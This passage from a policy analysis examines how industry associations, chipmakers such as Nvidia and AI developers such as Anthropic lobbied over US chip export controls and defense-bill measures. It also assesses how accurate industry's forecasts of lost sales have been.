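Support from inside the executive branch fits the results better. Satellite makers succeeded after Defense Secretary Robert Gates backed reform, and Alter thinks his support made it much harder for supporters of strict controls in Congress to resist. The White House also supported drone makers. On AI chips, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that supporters of strict controls mostly prevailed from 2022, and that BIS kept adding rules until January 2025. Industry objected for much of that time, but the quotas ended only under a new administration.

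The annual defense bill is a closer comparison, because industry groups fought chip controls in it two years in a row. In 2025 the White House lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, according to the Washington Post opinion piece *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, and negotiators left it out. The act was also in a weak position because the House version of the bill contained nothing comparable, as CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* pointed out.

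In 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) asked the armed services committees to remove the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would have the US government press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

This time the White House had given lawmakers technical help with the bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to include all three in the final defense bill, and Senator Tim Scott's endorsement was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal writes that the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress still has to pass the defense bill.

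Industry opposed the measures both times, so the change in the White House's role may explain the different outcome. But the comparison is imperfect because the bills differed, technical help is not an endorsement, and the scandal at Nvidia broke in November, after lawmakers had started adding the measures but before Scott agreed to them.

Six cases also cannot prove that associations need official support. Associations may have helped create that support, and officials who already agreed with industry may have sought out its arguments. But the record contains no clear case of an association forcing a major change on an administration determined to prevent it.

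### AI developers against chipmakers

For most of this history, companies either opposed export controls or kept quiet about them. According to the Washington Post piece, hardly any companies publicly supported earlier rounds of chip controls, even when they would have benefited from a Chinese competitor losing access to technology.

According to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act and Nvidia opposed it, while Meta and Google had not commented. The Act would have tightened restrictions on chip sales to China. All three supporters need large numbers of AI chips, and investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that they liked a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a license. That clause would have made it easier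 for cloud companies to equip their own data centers abroad.

Anthropic had asked for tighter controls before the bill appeared. In March 2025 it asked the White House to close the "loophole" that let Nvidia sell China the H20, citing the chip's strength at generating text. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls*, it wanted to lower the Diffusion Rule's limit on small orders because of the risk of smuggling. It also asked for more funding for BIS.

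The government required a license for the H20 the following month. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, since officials promised that summer to grant the licenses, and the limit on small orders never took effect. Anthropic's technical point about the H20 was sound regardless of its motives. Its position fits its warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, but the company also competes with Chinese developers and buys chips that China might otherwise get.

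In September 2026 Anthropic left ITI over the association's letter against the three chip bills. ITI, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, described the letter as the "broad consensus position" of its membership. That may be true, but lawmakers now know that an important AI developer disagrees. The split also makes it harder to dismiss supporters of strict controls as ignorant of the industry. Conservative groups, including Heritage Action and American Compass, also support the bills, so both sides now benefit from alliances.

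In another study, covering 2001 to 2022, Leung argues that some firms lobbied to build a coalition against trade with China and helped lawmakers present that opposition as a response to foreign misconduct. AI developers that support chip controls may be helping lawmakers in a similar way, since a bill backed by American technology companies is easier to defend against the charge that it will damage American technology.

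### Companies that lobby alone

Leung found that Nvidia reported $90,000 in lobbying spending for the last quarter of 2022, its first in recent years. By November 2025, it had spent $3.5 million that year, according to investingLive. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a $10 million effort to sell more chips to China. CBS News' sources said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

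Nvidia had good reasons to do this itself. The decisions on the H20 and H200 concerned named products, so Nvidia knew what it wanted and would receive most of the benefit. An association would have had to consider members that compete with Nvidia or buy from it. Associations are better suited to rules such as country quotas, which affect many companies in similar ways, because those companies need a common list of objections.

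Direct access doesn't guarantee success either. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized Nvidia's access, arguing that corporate profits might override national security. An association can partly protect a company from that criticism, because a request from a whole industry looks less like a private favor.

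### How accurate the loss forecasts were

Most of industry's largest forecasts cannot be checked, because the government changed or dropped the rules they were based on. The Computer Systems Policy Project predicted lost computer sales for 2000, but most encryption limits ended in January of that year. Google estimated how many licenses it would need under an intrusion software rule that BIS never adopted.

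Satellites allow a better test of industry's loss estimates because the controls lasted so long. The Aerospace Industries Association's estimate of lost revenue was more than three times the annual loss that companies reported in the government's 2007 survey. The estimate was probably too high, although companies did lose some sales because of the controls.

Companies have been more accurate about immediate losses on a known product. After the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), and later recorded a $4.5 billion charge. The first figure was about a fifth too high, but most of the loss was inventory, which Nvidia could count. Forecasts of technical progress were also fairly reliable, since ordinary computers kept passing the supercomputer limits.

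Predictions about the long-term effects are harder to support. ITIF, a think tank, argues that American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for research, so the United States could eventually lose its lead if they lose the Chinese market. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks and found no effect on innovation from recent controls. It discusses research spending and patent filings as possible signs of harm. The AI boom may have hidden some damage by raising sales elsewhere, and a company can lose a lot of revenue before it cuts research. The finding still counts against claims of quick and severe harm.

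Supporters of controls also have trouble showing their effects. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) notes that there is little hard evidence of what export controls achieved, even during the Cold War, when they lasted for decades. Officials setting a threshold may therefore have an exaggerated estimate of its cost and no reliable estimate of its benefit.
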